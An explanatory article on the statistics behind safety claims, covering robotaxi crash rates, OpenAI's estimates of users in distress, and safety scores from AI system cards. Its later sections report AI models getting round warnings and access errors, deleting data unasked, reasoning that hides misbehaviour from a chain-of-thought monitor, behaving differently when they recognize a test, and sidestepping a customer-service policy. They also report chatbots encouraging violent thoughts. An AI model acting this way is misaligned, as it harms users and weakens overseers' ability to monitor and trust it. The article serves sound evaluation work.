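The Poisson model assumes a constant rate, but companies keep changing their software. Restarting the count after each update would avoid pooling old versions with new ones, but it requires a large fleet. Waymo's benchmark for serious-injury crashes is 0.21 per million miles, so a new version would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it beats human drivers. Waymo drives millions of miles a week and could reach that in weeks, while a small fleet might not reach it before the next update.

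The model also assumes that one crash doesn't make another more likely. That is roughly true of human drivers, whose bad habits differ, but every car in a robotaxi fleet may have the same defect. Avride, a developer of automated cars, recalled 223 vehicles in August 2026 because its software could change lanes or merge without yielding. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* reports that NHTSA had identified 16 crashes, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Avride said its incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage, which could be true even though the defect was present throughout the fleet. Shared software can also be fixed quickly across a fleet, and Avride planned to update every affected car within 11 days of the recall.

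The rule of three can give too low an upper bound when one fault causes many crashes at once. Suppose a citywide power cut has a 1-in-50 chance of happening in any month, and makes 20 of a fleet's cars crash when it does. The fleet averages 4.8 such crashes a year. If the crashes were independent, the chance of a year without any would be less than 1%, but here it is 0.98^12, or 78%. After such a year, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 crashes a year, which is below the true average.

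Tesla checks its counts for clumping by comparing their variance with their mean, which should be equal under the Poisson model. For minor collisions with FSD, the variance was 1.1 to 1.3 times the mean, so there was little sign of clumping. For manual driving on freeways, the ratio was 2.9, and Tesla switched to a model that allows for the extra spread. The check is good practice, but it can't detect a fault that nothing has triggered yet.

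Miles driven in one setting may be weak evidence of safety in another. The cities in Waymo's data have no appreciable snow, so its record isn't evidence of how its cars would perform in a Minnesota winter. A company that expands to new roads or weather should report those conditions separately until it has enough events there for a meaningful rate.

A company that keeps checking its data can choose to publish when the numbers look best. Suppose a fleet averages one crash per 100,000 miles and drives 3 million miles, with about 30 crashes. Any particular gap between crashes has only a 5% chance of being longer than 300,000 miles, but there is a 78% chance that at least one of the 30 gaps is that long. If the company advertises its longest stretch without a crash, applying the rule of three to that stretch will make the fleet look safer than it is. Publishing on a fixed schedule prevents this.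 Waymo updates its data in line with federal reporting dates, and says it publishes benchmarks in advance and tests an outcome only once it expects to have enough miles. Waymo's difference of 3 crashes against 58 is also much too large to be explained by repeated checking.

Someone who tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level should expect one to look significant by chance. Companies can also advertise the most impressive of several real effects. Waymo could accurately advertise its 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes or its 48% reduction in rear-end injury crashes. It publishes the full set of results, so readers can compare any headline figure with the others, including head-on airbag crashes, where the difference between 9 crashes and an expected 13 could easily be chance. Readers can't check a claim like "zero notable incidents" without knowing the rule for what counts as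 notable.

### Near misses and human takeovers

Because serious crashes accumulate slowly, companies and regulators also look at more frequent events. Automatic emergency braking activates about 650 times per million miles when European owners drive their Teslas manually on local streets. At that rate, a fleet would need about 150,000 miles to record 96 activations, enough to estimate the rate to within 20%. Estimating the death rate with the same precision takes 8.8 billion miles, according to RAND.

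A substitute measure is useful only if it rises and falls with the harm it stands for. Tesla's North American data allow a rough test, because they include emergency braking and crashes on the same types of road. With FSD on, emergency braking activated 74% to 84% less often than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, while airbag crashes were 40% to 69% less frequent. Both were lower, but the difference in braking was larger, so the substitute exaggerated the benefit. A regulator that has only braking data from Europe should not expect crashes to fall by the same percentage. The relationship could weaken if engineers tuned the software to avoid triggering emergency braking, for example by slowing early in ways that make rear-end collisions more likely.

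Takeovers are harder to interpret because they depend on the driver as well as the software. Drivers may take over out of caution when the car was about to stop anyway, or miss a real danger because they are complacent. Tesla treats falling takeover rates as a sign that FSD is becoming more reliable and drivers more comfortable with it. Those are different explanations, and greater comfort could make driving less safe if drivers pay less attention. Takeovers are more informative when engineers simulate what would have happened without them, which Kalra and Paddock say developers do. A count of simulated crashes measures safety much more directly than a count of takeovers, although outsiders would need to check the simulator.

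Simulation can also test more directly whether driverless cars would prevent deaths. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of a human driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful early evidence that Waymo's cars would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers now cause. But a reconstruction tests only crashes that human drivers have already had, and driverless cars can fail in new ways, as a Cruise car did when it dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over.

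## Estimating how many chatbot users are in distress

A car crash leaves damage that a driver, an insurer or a police officer can record. Distress often leaves no such record, so a chatbot developer has to infer it from what people type. The best-known attempt is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It gives three estimates of prevalence, the share of users, or of messages, that show a given condition in a given period:

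| Condition | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages | Users, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (broader definition) | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations. Mania is a state of extreme energy and abnormally high or irritable mood.

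OpenAI published only the percentages. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* and other outlets calculated the number of people from ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, a total that depends on how OpenAI counts users. Some got the numbers wrong. Futurism, for example, reported that 2.4 million people were confiding suicidal thoughts, but 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million. The three groups also overlap, so adding them counts some people more than once.

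### How OpenAI made the estimates

OpenAI first wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to the signs it would count. Its guide to emotional reliance, for example, separates healthy use from an exclusive attachment that harms someone's relationships, well-being or obligations. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions, and an automated system searched for matching conversations.

More than 170 clinicians contributed to the wider project, mostly by writing model answers and rating ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI does not report that any of them read a sample of the flagged conversations to judge how many of those users seemed to be in distress, although this would have been the most informative check on the prevalence figures.

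OpenAI called the figures an "initial analysis" and warned that they might "change materially" as its definitions, methods and users changed. But it gave no error rates or ranges for any of the three estimates. Mistakes by the detector are a bigger danger than chance error, which is minor with so many users.

### Why rare conditions are hard to count

Suppose 0.05% of a chatbot's users, or 500 in every million, are affected by some condition. A detector finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It correctly flags 400 people, misses 100, and wrongly flags about 500 of the 999,500 who are unaffected. The company sees about 900 flagged users, or 0.09%, nearly double the true share. Only 44% of the flagged users are affected, even though the detector correctly clears 99.95% of unaffected users.

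If the company knows its detector's error rates, it can correct for them. The flagged share is made up of affected users whom the detector finds and unaffected users whom it flags by mistake:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (0.09% − 0.05%) / (80% − 0.05%), or 0.05%.

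The result is extremely sensitive to the false-alarm rate. OpenAI hasn't said whether its 0.07% is the raw flagged share or a corrected one. If it is the raw share, and the detector finds 80% of affected users, the true figure could be anywhere in this table:

| False-alarm rate | Corrected share of users | Users, out of 800 million | Flagged users who are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.088% | 700,000 | 100% |
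| 0.02% | 0.063% | 500,000 | 71% |
| 0.05% | 0.025% | 200,000 | 29% |
| 0.06% | 0.013% | 100,000 | 14% |
| 0.07% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Missed cases lower the estimate. If the detector found only 40% of affected users instead of 80%, every corrected share above zero would double. So 560,000 could be too high or too low, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, explaining that even a highly accurate test for a disease affecting one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It says it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

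Measuring such a low false-alarm rate directly is laborious. To estimate a rate of 0.05% to within a fifth, reviewers would need to find about 96 false alarms, which means reading the conversations of some 190,000 unaffected users. It is much easier to read the flagged cases. A random 1,000 of them would show what share is genuine to within about 3 percentage points, and the company could then use an equivalent formula:

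true share = flagged share × share of flagged users who are affected / detection rate

The detection rate is still difficult to measure, because it depends on how many people the detector missed. In the example, it missed 100 people among 999,100 unflagged users, so reading the conversations of 10,000 unflagged users chosen at random would find about one of them. A company can find missed people more efficiently by checking users who scored just below the detector's threshold, but it will then overlook people whose distress the detector doesn't recognize at all.

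Heavy use can also raise the chance of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags one message in 100,000, someone who sends 50 messages a week has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm that week, and someone who sends 500 has a 0.5% chance. Heavy users would then seem more distressed than light users even if they weren't.

### Users and messages, weeks and years

The message shares look more reassuring than the user shares, but they describe the same people. If someone sends 40 messages in a week and one is about a plan for suicide, that person counts as an affected user even though only one of their 40 messages counts as affected. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* reports that ChatGPT received 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so 0.01% is around 1.8 million messages a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is roughly three for each of the 560,000 users,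 although the 0.01% is heavily rounded.

The same division would be misleading for suicide because OpenAI's user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while its message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general.

Converting a weekly share of users into a yearly one requires knowing how many people are counted in more than one week. If the same 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly share would also be 0.15%. If different people showed them each week, with no one counted twice, it would be 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%. For a fixed group of 800 million users, the yearly total could therefore be anywhere from 1.2 million to about 62 million people. OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing monthly and yearly figures from the same data.

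OpenAI's numbers can't be compared directly with rates in the general population. Platformer sets them beside a US estimate that 12.6% of people aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That estimate covers a year, one country and one age group, and it includes thoughts that fall well short of a plan. Such surveys also ask people directly, whereas OpenAI can count only those who brought the subject up with ChatGPT. OpenAI's much lower figure of 0.15% therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT users are in better mental health than other people, or that the chatbot protects them.

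### What prevalence can't show about cause

OpenAI counts very different cases equally. One user may have developed a delusion over weeks of flattering replies, while another may already have been suicidal and called a helpline because ChatGPT suggested it. A third may have had a manic episode that would have run the same course without a chatbot.

A change in prevalence would be just as ambiguous. Platformer hoped that OpenAI would publish new data within a year showing whether its changes had made these harms less common. But if ChatGPT became better at helping people in crisis, more of them might turn to it, which would raise the share of users in distress. The share could also fall because distressed users had left or had learned not to mention certain subjects.

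To determine whether chatbots affect users' distress, researchers need to know how those users would have fared without them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than a group on a waiting list did. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot can ease distress, but it doesn't show how a general-purpose product like ChatGPT affects someone prone to psychosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that existing reports can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

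### Claims that the replies improved

OpenAI published the prevalence figures alongside an announcement that an update to its GPT-5 model had made ChatGPT's replies safer. It measured the improvement in three ways:

| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired replies in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall in undesired replies on hard cases, compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Replies passing an automated test on hard cases, August's GPT-5 and the update |
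|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other mental health issues | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

The figures for real use are the most relevant to users, but OpenAI reported them as relative changes without giving starting rates. It also used the same taxonomies to train the model and to track its performance. If the taxonomies omit some kind of harmful reply, the measured rate could fall while that kind of reply stayed as common as before.

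Clinicians are better placed to notice such omissions. Those who rated more than 1,800 replies found a smaller improvement, but they compared the update with a different, older model. They agreed with each other about whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had each chosen between yes and no at random.

Some outside evidence supports OpenAI here. An MIT lab that had previously worked with the company found that the new model did significantly better in simulated mental health crises, according to a New York Times investigation excerpted in MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Together, the results make a real improvement likely, but its size in ordinary use is uncertain.

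ChatGPT's automated score for suicide and self-harm was 91%. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to provoke bad replies, so the failure rate in real use could be much lower than 9%. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* misreports the score as an admission that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time.

### The critics and OpenAI's updates

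Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, responded that week in a New York Times essay, reprinted in DT Next's *Moral hazard*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently announced that the company had mitigated the mental health problems linked to ChatGPT and would allow erotic content for adults. Adler called the new statistics a small step, but objected that without earlier figures for comparison, nobody could tell whether things had improved. He wants regular reports, perhaps every quarter, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other kinds of harm.

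Adler is right about prevalence, although OpenAI did compare its replies with those of earlier models. OpenAI may not have had a baseline to publish. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that when disturbing conversations began to spread, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI could still create a baseline by running its current detector on any older conversations it has kept.

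Jason Nagata, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, said that 0.07% is "actually quite significant" at population scale, according to Arise News' *OpenAI reveals 0.07% of ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis*. The psychiatric case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* cautions that OpenAI's results were not peer reviewed and that automated analysis may have affected their validity. Both points are fair. Even 100,000 people a week would be a serious public health matter, but a health service would need to know whether to plan for 100,000 or 700,000.

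OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered Adler's request for quarterly figures. It had already warned that later measurements might not be directly comparable because its tools would keep changing. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told Platformer that the company was exploring easier ways to connect users with mental health experts or an emergency contact, and that it needed to do much more work with experts on the best approach.

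The updates since then give no new prevalence estimates. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, reports 900 million weekly users and new tests that simulate long conversations. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe replies had improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm and by 16% in those about harming others, again without giving the starting rates.

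In October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on teenagers. Teenage users spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and nearly half of those who see a reminder to take a break stop within five minutes, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters story. The finding about reminders needs a comparison group, because many conversations would have ended within five minutes anyway. OpenAI could show the reminder to a random half of eligible users and compare the two groups.

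That same day, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, published *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which tested whether OpenAI's systems detect distress. ChatGPT is supposed to alert parents with linked accounts when a teenager discusses suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Testers discussed these subjects explicitly on more than a dozen new linked accounts, and no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that the link can take hours to become active, so most tests may have finished before the alerts were working. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

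These tests don't give a detection rate for the 2025 estimates, since OpenAI may use a different detector for parental alerts. But they show that outsiders can look for missed cases without reading private conversations, by creating the cases themselves. OpenAI could settle the dispute over timing by publishing how often its alerts fail and how long they take. The Youth AI Safety Institute had already requested these figures in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*.

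### Figures for Anthropic's Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzes 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. It finds a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them, and signs that such distortion had happened in 0.048%.

The first number resembles OpenAI's 0.07% only by coincidence. It is a share of conversations, based on how they might affect someone's beliefs, while OpenAI's figure is the share of users who show signs of psychosis.

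The paper's 95% confidence interval for actual distortion, 0.045% to 0.052%, doesn't account for errors by the automated classifier. The 0.048% rate amounts to about 720 flagged conversations. If the classifier wrongly flagged just 0.02% of ordinary conversations, about 300 of the 720 would be mistakes. The correctly flagged conversations would then be 0.028% of the total, far below the interval.

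Anthropic has also found that people who come to Claude for support or companionship usually express more positive feelings as a conversation goes on. The company takes this as a sign that Claude doesn't reinforce negative patterns. That may be true for someone who is lonely or anxious, but mood is a poor measure of whether Claude reinforces delusions, because a person who becomes convinced they have a divine mission may sound happier as the conversation continues.

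### Evidence from patients and chat logs

Independent researchers have mostly studied people already known to be in trouble. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 accounts from users, relatives and others who responded to a survey about such harms. Delusions appeared in 55% of the accounts and previous mental illness in 32%. Those percentages cover only the accounts given in the survey, so they don't measure how common delusions are among chatbot users in general.

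Moore and colleagues obtained the complete chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them through a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. The researchers had excluded logs without signs of delusion, so high rates were expected and can't be applied to ordinary users. The study is more useful for showing what happens in severe cases. For example, when users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them about a third of the time. *DelusionEval* (2026) has since turned real conversations of this kind into 677 test histories, which developers can use to compare models.

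Moore and colleagues also published a check of their detector, which OpenAI has not done for its prevalence estimates. They used an AI model to label the messages and compared its labels with their own on a sample of 560. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.566, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers agreed with each other only slightly better, at 0.613. Because even careful readers often disagree about these messages, a detector's error rate depends on whose labels it is compared with.

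The closest thing to an independent prevalence estimate comes from Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. They ran a keyword search on the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. Two raters then read the notes of patients with a psychotic disorder and found 28 people, or 0.013% of all the patients, whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis.

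The hospital's figure, OpenAI's 0.07% of users and its 0.01% of messages measure different things, so Bergson and colleagues are wrong to write that the first "converges" with the other two. The hospital's figure covers psychiatric patients over more than three years, and counts only cases in which a clinician learned about the chatbot use, thought it made things worse and wrote that down. OpenAI's user figure covers everyone who used ChatGPT in a given week, and includes people whose psychosis had nothing to do with ChatGPT. A large error in either figure wouldn't affect the other.

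The hospital study is better evidence about who is vulnerable. Of the 28 patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, a much larger share than among psychotic patients whose chatbot use was harmless. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Most of the cases, 24, date from after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering users. But chatbot use was also growing quickly, and clinicians were becoming more likely to ask about it. The researchers say their design can't establish causation.

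### What outsiders would need

OpenAI could make its estimates much easier to check without publishing anyone's conversations. It could release its full definitions, with invented examples of borderline cases, so that clinicians could judge whether the definitions fit. It could also report, with each prevalence figure, the raw share flagged by the detector, the detector's estimated error rates, and the corrected result with a range that reflects uncertainty about those error rates.

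OpenAI could answer Adler's objection with a series of figures over time, provided that a new detector didn't create a false trend. If the old detector flagged 0.07% of users in a given month and a new one flagged 0.05% of the same users, the difference would be due to the detectors. OpenAI could link the old figures to the new ones by running both detectors on the same month's data whenever it changes methods.

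The error rates need an outside check. Independent clinicians could review a random sample of flagged users, a larger sample of unflagged users and some whom the detector nearly flagged, mixed together. They should not know which users the detector flagged, since that could sway their judgment. At least two should read each case, because clinicians often disagree. They could work on OpenAI's secure systems, with names and other identifying details removed.

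Laura Reiley, a journalist whose daughter discussed suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT before dying in 2025, has asked OpenAI to let researchers study the conversations of users who have died, according to Giacomazzo's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*. Those conversations could show where safeguards failed, but estimating how many users are in distress would still require a sample of ordinary users.

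In a pilot in the spring of 2026, Anthropic let outside organizations commission their own analyses of real conversations from Claude's consumer plans. Anthropic paid for the work and reviewed all the results for quality, privacy and safety before the organizations saw them. A prevalence check could follow the same model, but the outside reviewers would need to choose the sample themselves and be free to publish an error rate the company didn't like.

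## Safety and accuracy scores from a company's own tests

OpenAI's distress estimates came from real conversations, but most scores in a system card come from test prompts that the developer wrote or picked. The developer runs the model on these prompts, often several times each, because the same prompt can produce different replies. A grader, usually another AI model with written instructions, marks each reply as acceptable or not, and the developer publishes the share of acceptable replies.

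For example, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on election abuse with 300 harmful prompts and 300 legitimate ones. The legitimate prompts are necessary because a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. Opus 5 handled all 300 harmful prompts safely and refused almost none of the legitimate ones. By the rule of three, zero failures in 300 prompts is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1% on prompts of that kind. Anthropic also ran 120 longer conversations in which a simulated user gradually pushed for something harmful. The model behaved appropriately throughout 91% of them.

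### A harmlessness score for Claude

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives two overall scores for single harmful requests, each the percentage of requests for which the model's reply did not help with the harm. The model scored 94.67% on its own, as software developers can use it in their products. It scored 99.53% in claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, which adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation).

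Anthropic's rule for counting failures is deliberately strict. In one test, the model declined to name a dose of a drug to inject but explained how to make an injection safer, and the grader counted that as a failure. Many of the failing replies discouraged drug use, and a harm reduction worker might have approved of some of them.

The test uses harmful prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages, so the score measures how often the model fails when given a harmful request. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what share of claude.ai conversations contain such a request, but if it were one in 1,000, a failure rate of 0.47% would mean about five harmful replies per million conversations.

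Anthropic also ran earlier models on the same test. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33% of prompts, 83% more often than Claude Mythos 5, which failed on 2.91%. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 and its predecessor Fable 5 failed at nearly the same rate, 0.47% and 0.46%. The higher failure rate therefore matters mainly to companies that build on the model without adding their own instructions.

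The scores also depend on the length of the conversation:

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Without a system prompt | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, single message: harmless replies | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Legitimate requests on sensitive subjects: refusals | 0% | 0.34% |
| Child safety, single message: harmless replies | 99.90% | 99.98% |
| Child safety, long conversation: appropriate throughout | 84% | 100% |

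Anthropic could truthfully advertise a child safety score of either 99.9% or 84%, depending on which of two tests it cites, both run without a system prompt. The test with the 84% score is harder, partly because a single bad reply fails the whole conversation.

Anthropic ran most of the card's tests itself, and readers can't regrade the replies. But it published a score that makes its new model look worse than the old one, which is a reason to trust the card somewhat more. Neither score reflects the extra monitoring Anthropic applies in real use, so actual failures could be rarer.

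### A misbehavior count for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (34 versus 73). OpenAI had both models redo the last step of 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. Another AI model simulated the tools they used. An automated monitor flagged behavior that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

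This figure does well on several of the five questions. OpenAI reports the number of tasks, so readers can calculate the rates, 0.063% for Astra and 0.135% for Sol, and the absolute fall, about 7 flags per 10,000 tasks. Both models did the same tasks, so differences in task difficulty can't explain the fall. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the 95% confidence intervals, about 24 to 48 flags for Astra and 57 to 92 for Sol, don't overlap.

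The monitor is a bigger worry because it may have missed more of Astra's misbehavior than Sol's. It judged misbehavior from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and OpenAI's other tests found that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehavior but only 60% of Astra's, the true counts would be about 81 for Sol and 57 for Astra, a fall of 30% instead of 53%. The whole improvement would be an illusion only if the monitor were less than half as good at catching Astra's misbehavior as Sol's. That seems unlikely, because Astra also did better in tests of the models' actions. When a warning or an access error blocked them, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

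The tasks came from OpenAI's employees, whose work differs from that of most customers. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about risk inside the company. An outsider would need those confidential tasks to repeat the count.

### How a score can change when the model doesn't

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* reported a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% a year later, about four times the failure rate, but the two scores aren't comparable because Anthropic added harder safeguard tests in February 2026 and has updated its test sets since. Developers have a good reason to make tests harder, because a test that every model passes can't show which one is better. Easier prompts would raise a score, and that change would be just as hard to notice. A fair comparison requires running the old model on the new prompts, which both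 labs do, though only for their recent models.

Comparisons between companies can have the same fault. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a cybersecurity score of 76.3% for the company's Mythos 5.2 model next to 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. According to a footnote, each lab's scores are based on different tasks, so the gap could come entirely from the tasks.

The grading rule can reverse a ranking. Long answers tend to score higher on HealthBench, a test set for health questions, because they have more chances to include the points a grader is looking for. OpenAI therefore deducts points for long answers and adds some for short ones. GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra before that adjustment (58.4 to 56.9) but lower after it (56.5 to 58.3). Adjusting for length is sensible, and OpenAI published both versions, but a company that published only one could choose which model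 came out ahead. OpenAI also corrected Astra's HealthBench scores nearly three weeks after the launch because it had misconfigured the test.

A grader can also be wrong about what a good answer is. *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi's blog review of that model's system card, describes a customer-service test in which the correct response was to refuse a customer's request for a change. The model instead found a way to make the change that the rules didn't prohibit, and this was scored as a failure. Anthropic presented it as creative problem solving, but a company whose policy the model had sidestepped might also consider it a failure.

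Testing errors sometimes inflate a model's score. After Anthropic improved its check for answers reached in unintended ways, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on a web-research test slightly, from 83.97% to 83.73%.

Extra safeguards can matter much more. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks that offered chances to cause harm, such as making a purchase without permission. It ran them with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user:

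| Share of tasks with a harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 82% |
| With the policy, the default for users | 8.0% | 3.0% | 63% |

The 82% is the better measure of how much the model itself improved, while the 63% is closer to what customers would notice. The policy barely changed Astra's result, but it removed more than half of Sol's failures.

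Safeguards complicate accuracy scores as well. Claude Fable 5 blocked many questions about biology and cybersecurity and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent evaluators handled this in different ways. Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one with those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. On another test, which gave AI agents long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. A refusal is a failure for a customer who needs the work done, but it is little evidence of what the model could do without the safeguards.

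### One try or many

A score usually gives the chance that one reply is right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models give the right answer every time they are asked. The Google team wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

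The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then estimated the chance that a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, 16 right answers in all. That chance averaged 85.8% for the same five models, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

If a model gets c of its six answers to a question right, its single-try score is c/6. The chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is

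C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. A model with five right answers out of six therefore scores 83% on a single try but only 5/15, or 33%, on four. Multiplying the results for the four variants gives the score for the group.

Small differences grow quickly under this rule. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on consistency. Part of that gap came from refusals, which Kelly and colleagues counted as failures. Counting refusals and cut-off answers as correct would have raised Opus 5.5's consistency score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

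If errors occurred at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would give 16 right answers in a row only 61% of the time. The real scores are higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest came from questions it got right only sometimes. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers.

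The researchers kept only questions that had made at least one model fail during development, so these scores don't measure error rates in everyday use. They also don't show that people are more reliable than the models. Human testers, who had one try and no tools, got 90.8% of the original questions right, but that figure is inflated because the researchers had dropped any question that fewer than three of four people solved. Nobody tested people for consistency. A Gemini model graded the answers, which could have favored Google, but OpenAI's models took three of the top four places. A Claude model reviewed the answers marked wrong and considered only about 3% of them possibly correct.

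A single-try score is enough for someone asking a chatbot one question. Consistency matters more to a company that uses a model to read thousands of invoices, since a 3% error rate means 300 mistakes in every 10,000 invoices. A single-try score can also understate the risk in safety tests, because a user who gets a refusal can ask again. If a model gave a harmful reply 1% of the time, independently on each try, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 20 tries would be about 18%.

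### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. If it recognizes a share a of the tests and always behaves well in those, then

measured failure rate = (1 − a) × failure rate in real use

In OpenAI's replay of Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. According to the formula, recognition at that rate would hide only about a tenth of Astra's misbehavior, far too little to explain a 53% fall. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, the fall was 57%.

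A model can recognize a test without saying so. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the model could often distinguish tests from real use even when it didn't mention it. Measures of test recognition can also conflict. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that, for a later model, one measure went up while another went down, and Anthropic believed the second was wrong.

Recognition was much more common in some other tests of Astra. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning Astra was set to do. At a recognition rate of 50%, the formula would give a real failure rate twice the measured one. But the measured rate can also be too high because, as OpenAI points out, a model may act carelessly when it believes nothing in a test is real.

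### Four vendor claims that outsiders tested

Epic, a large US supplier of hospital software, sold hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. AUC is the chance that the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher risk score than one who doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold used in the study, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, and only 12% of the stays that triggered an alert involved sepsis.

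Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model. Tuning the threshold would change how many cases the model misses, but not the AUC, which covers all thresholds. In 2022 Epic overhauled the model and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

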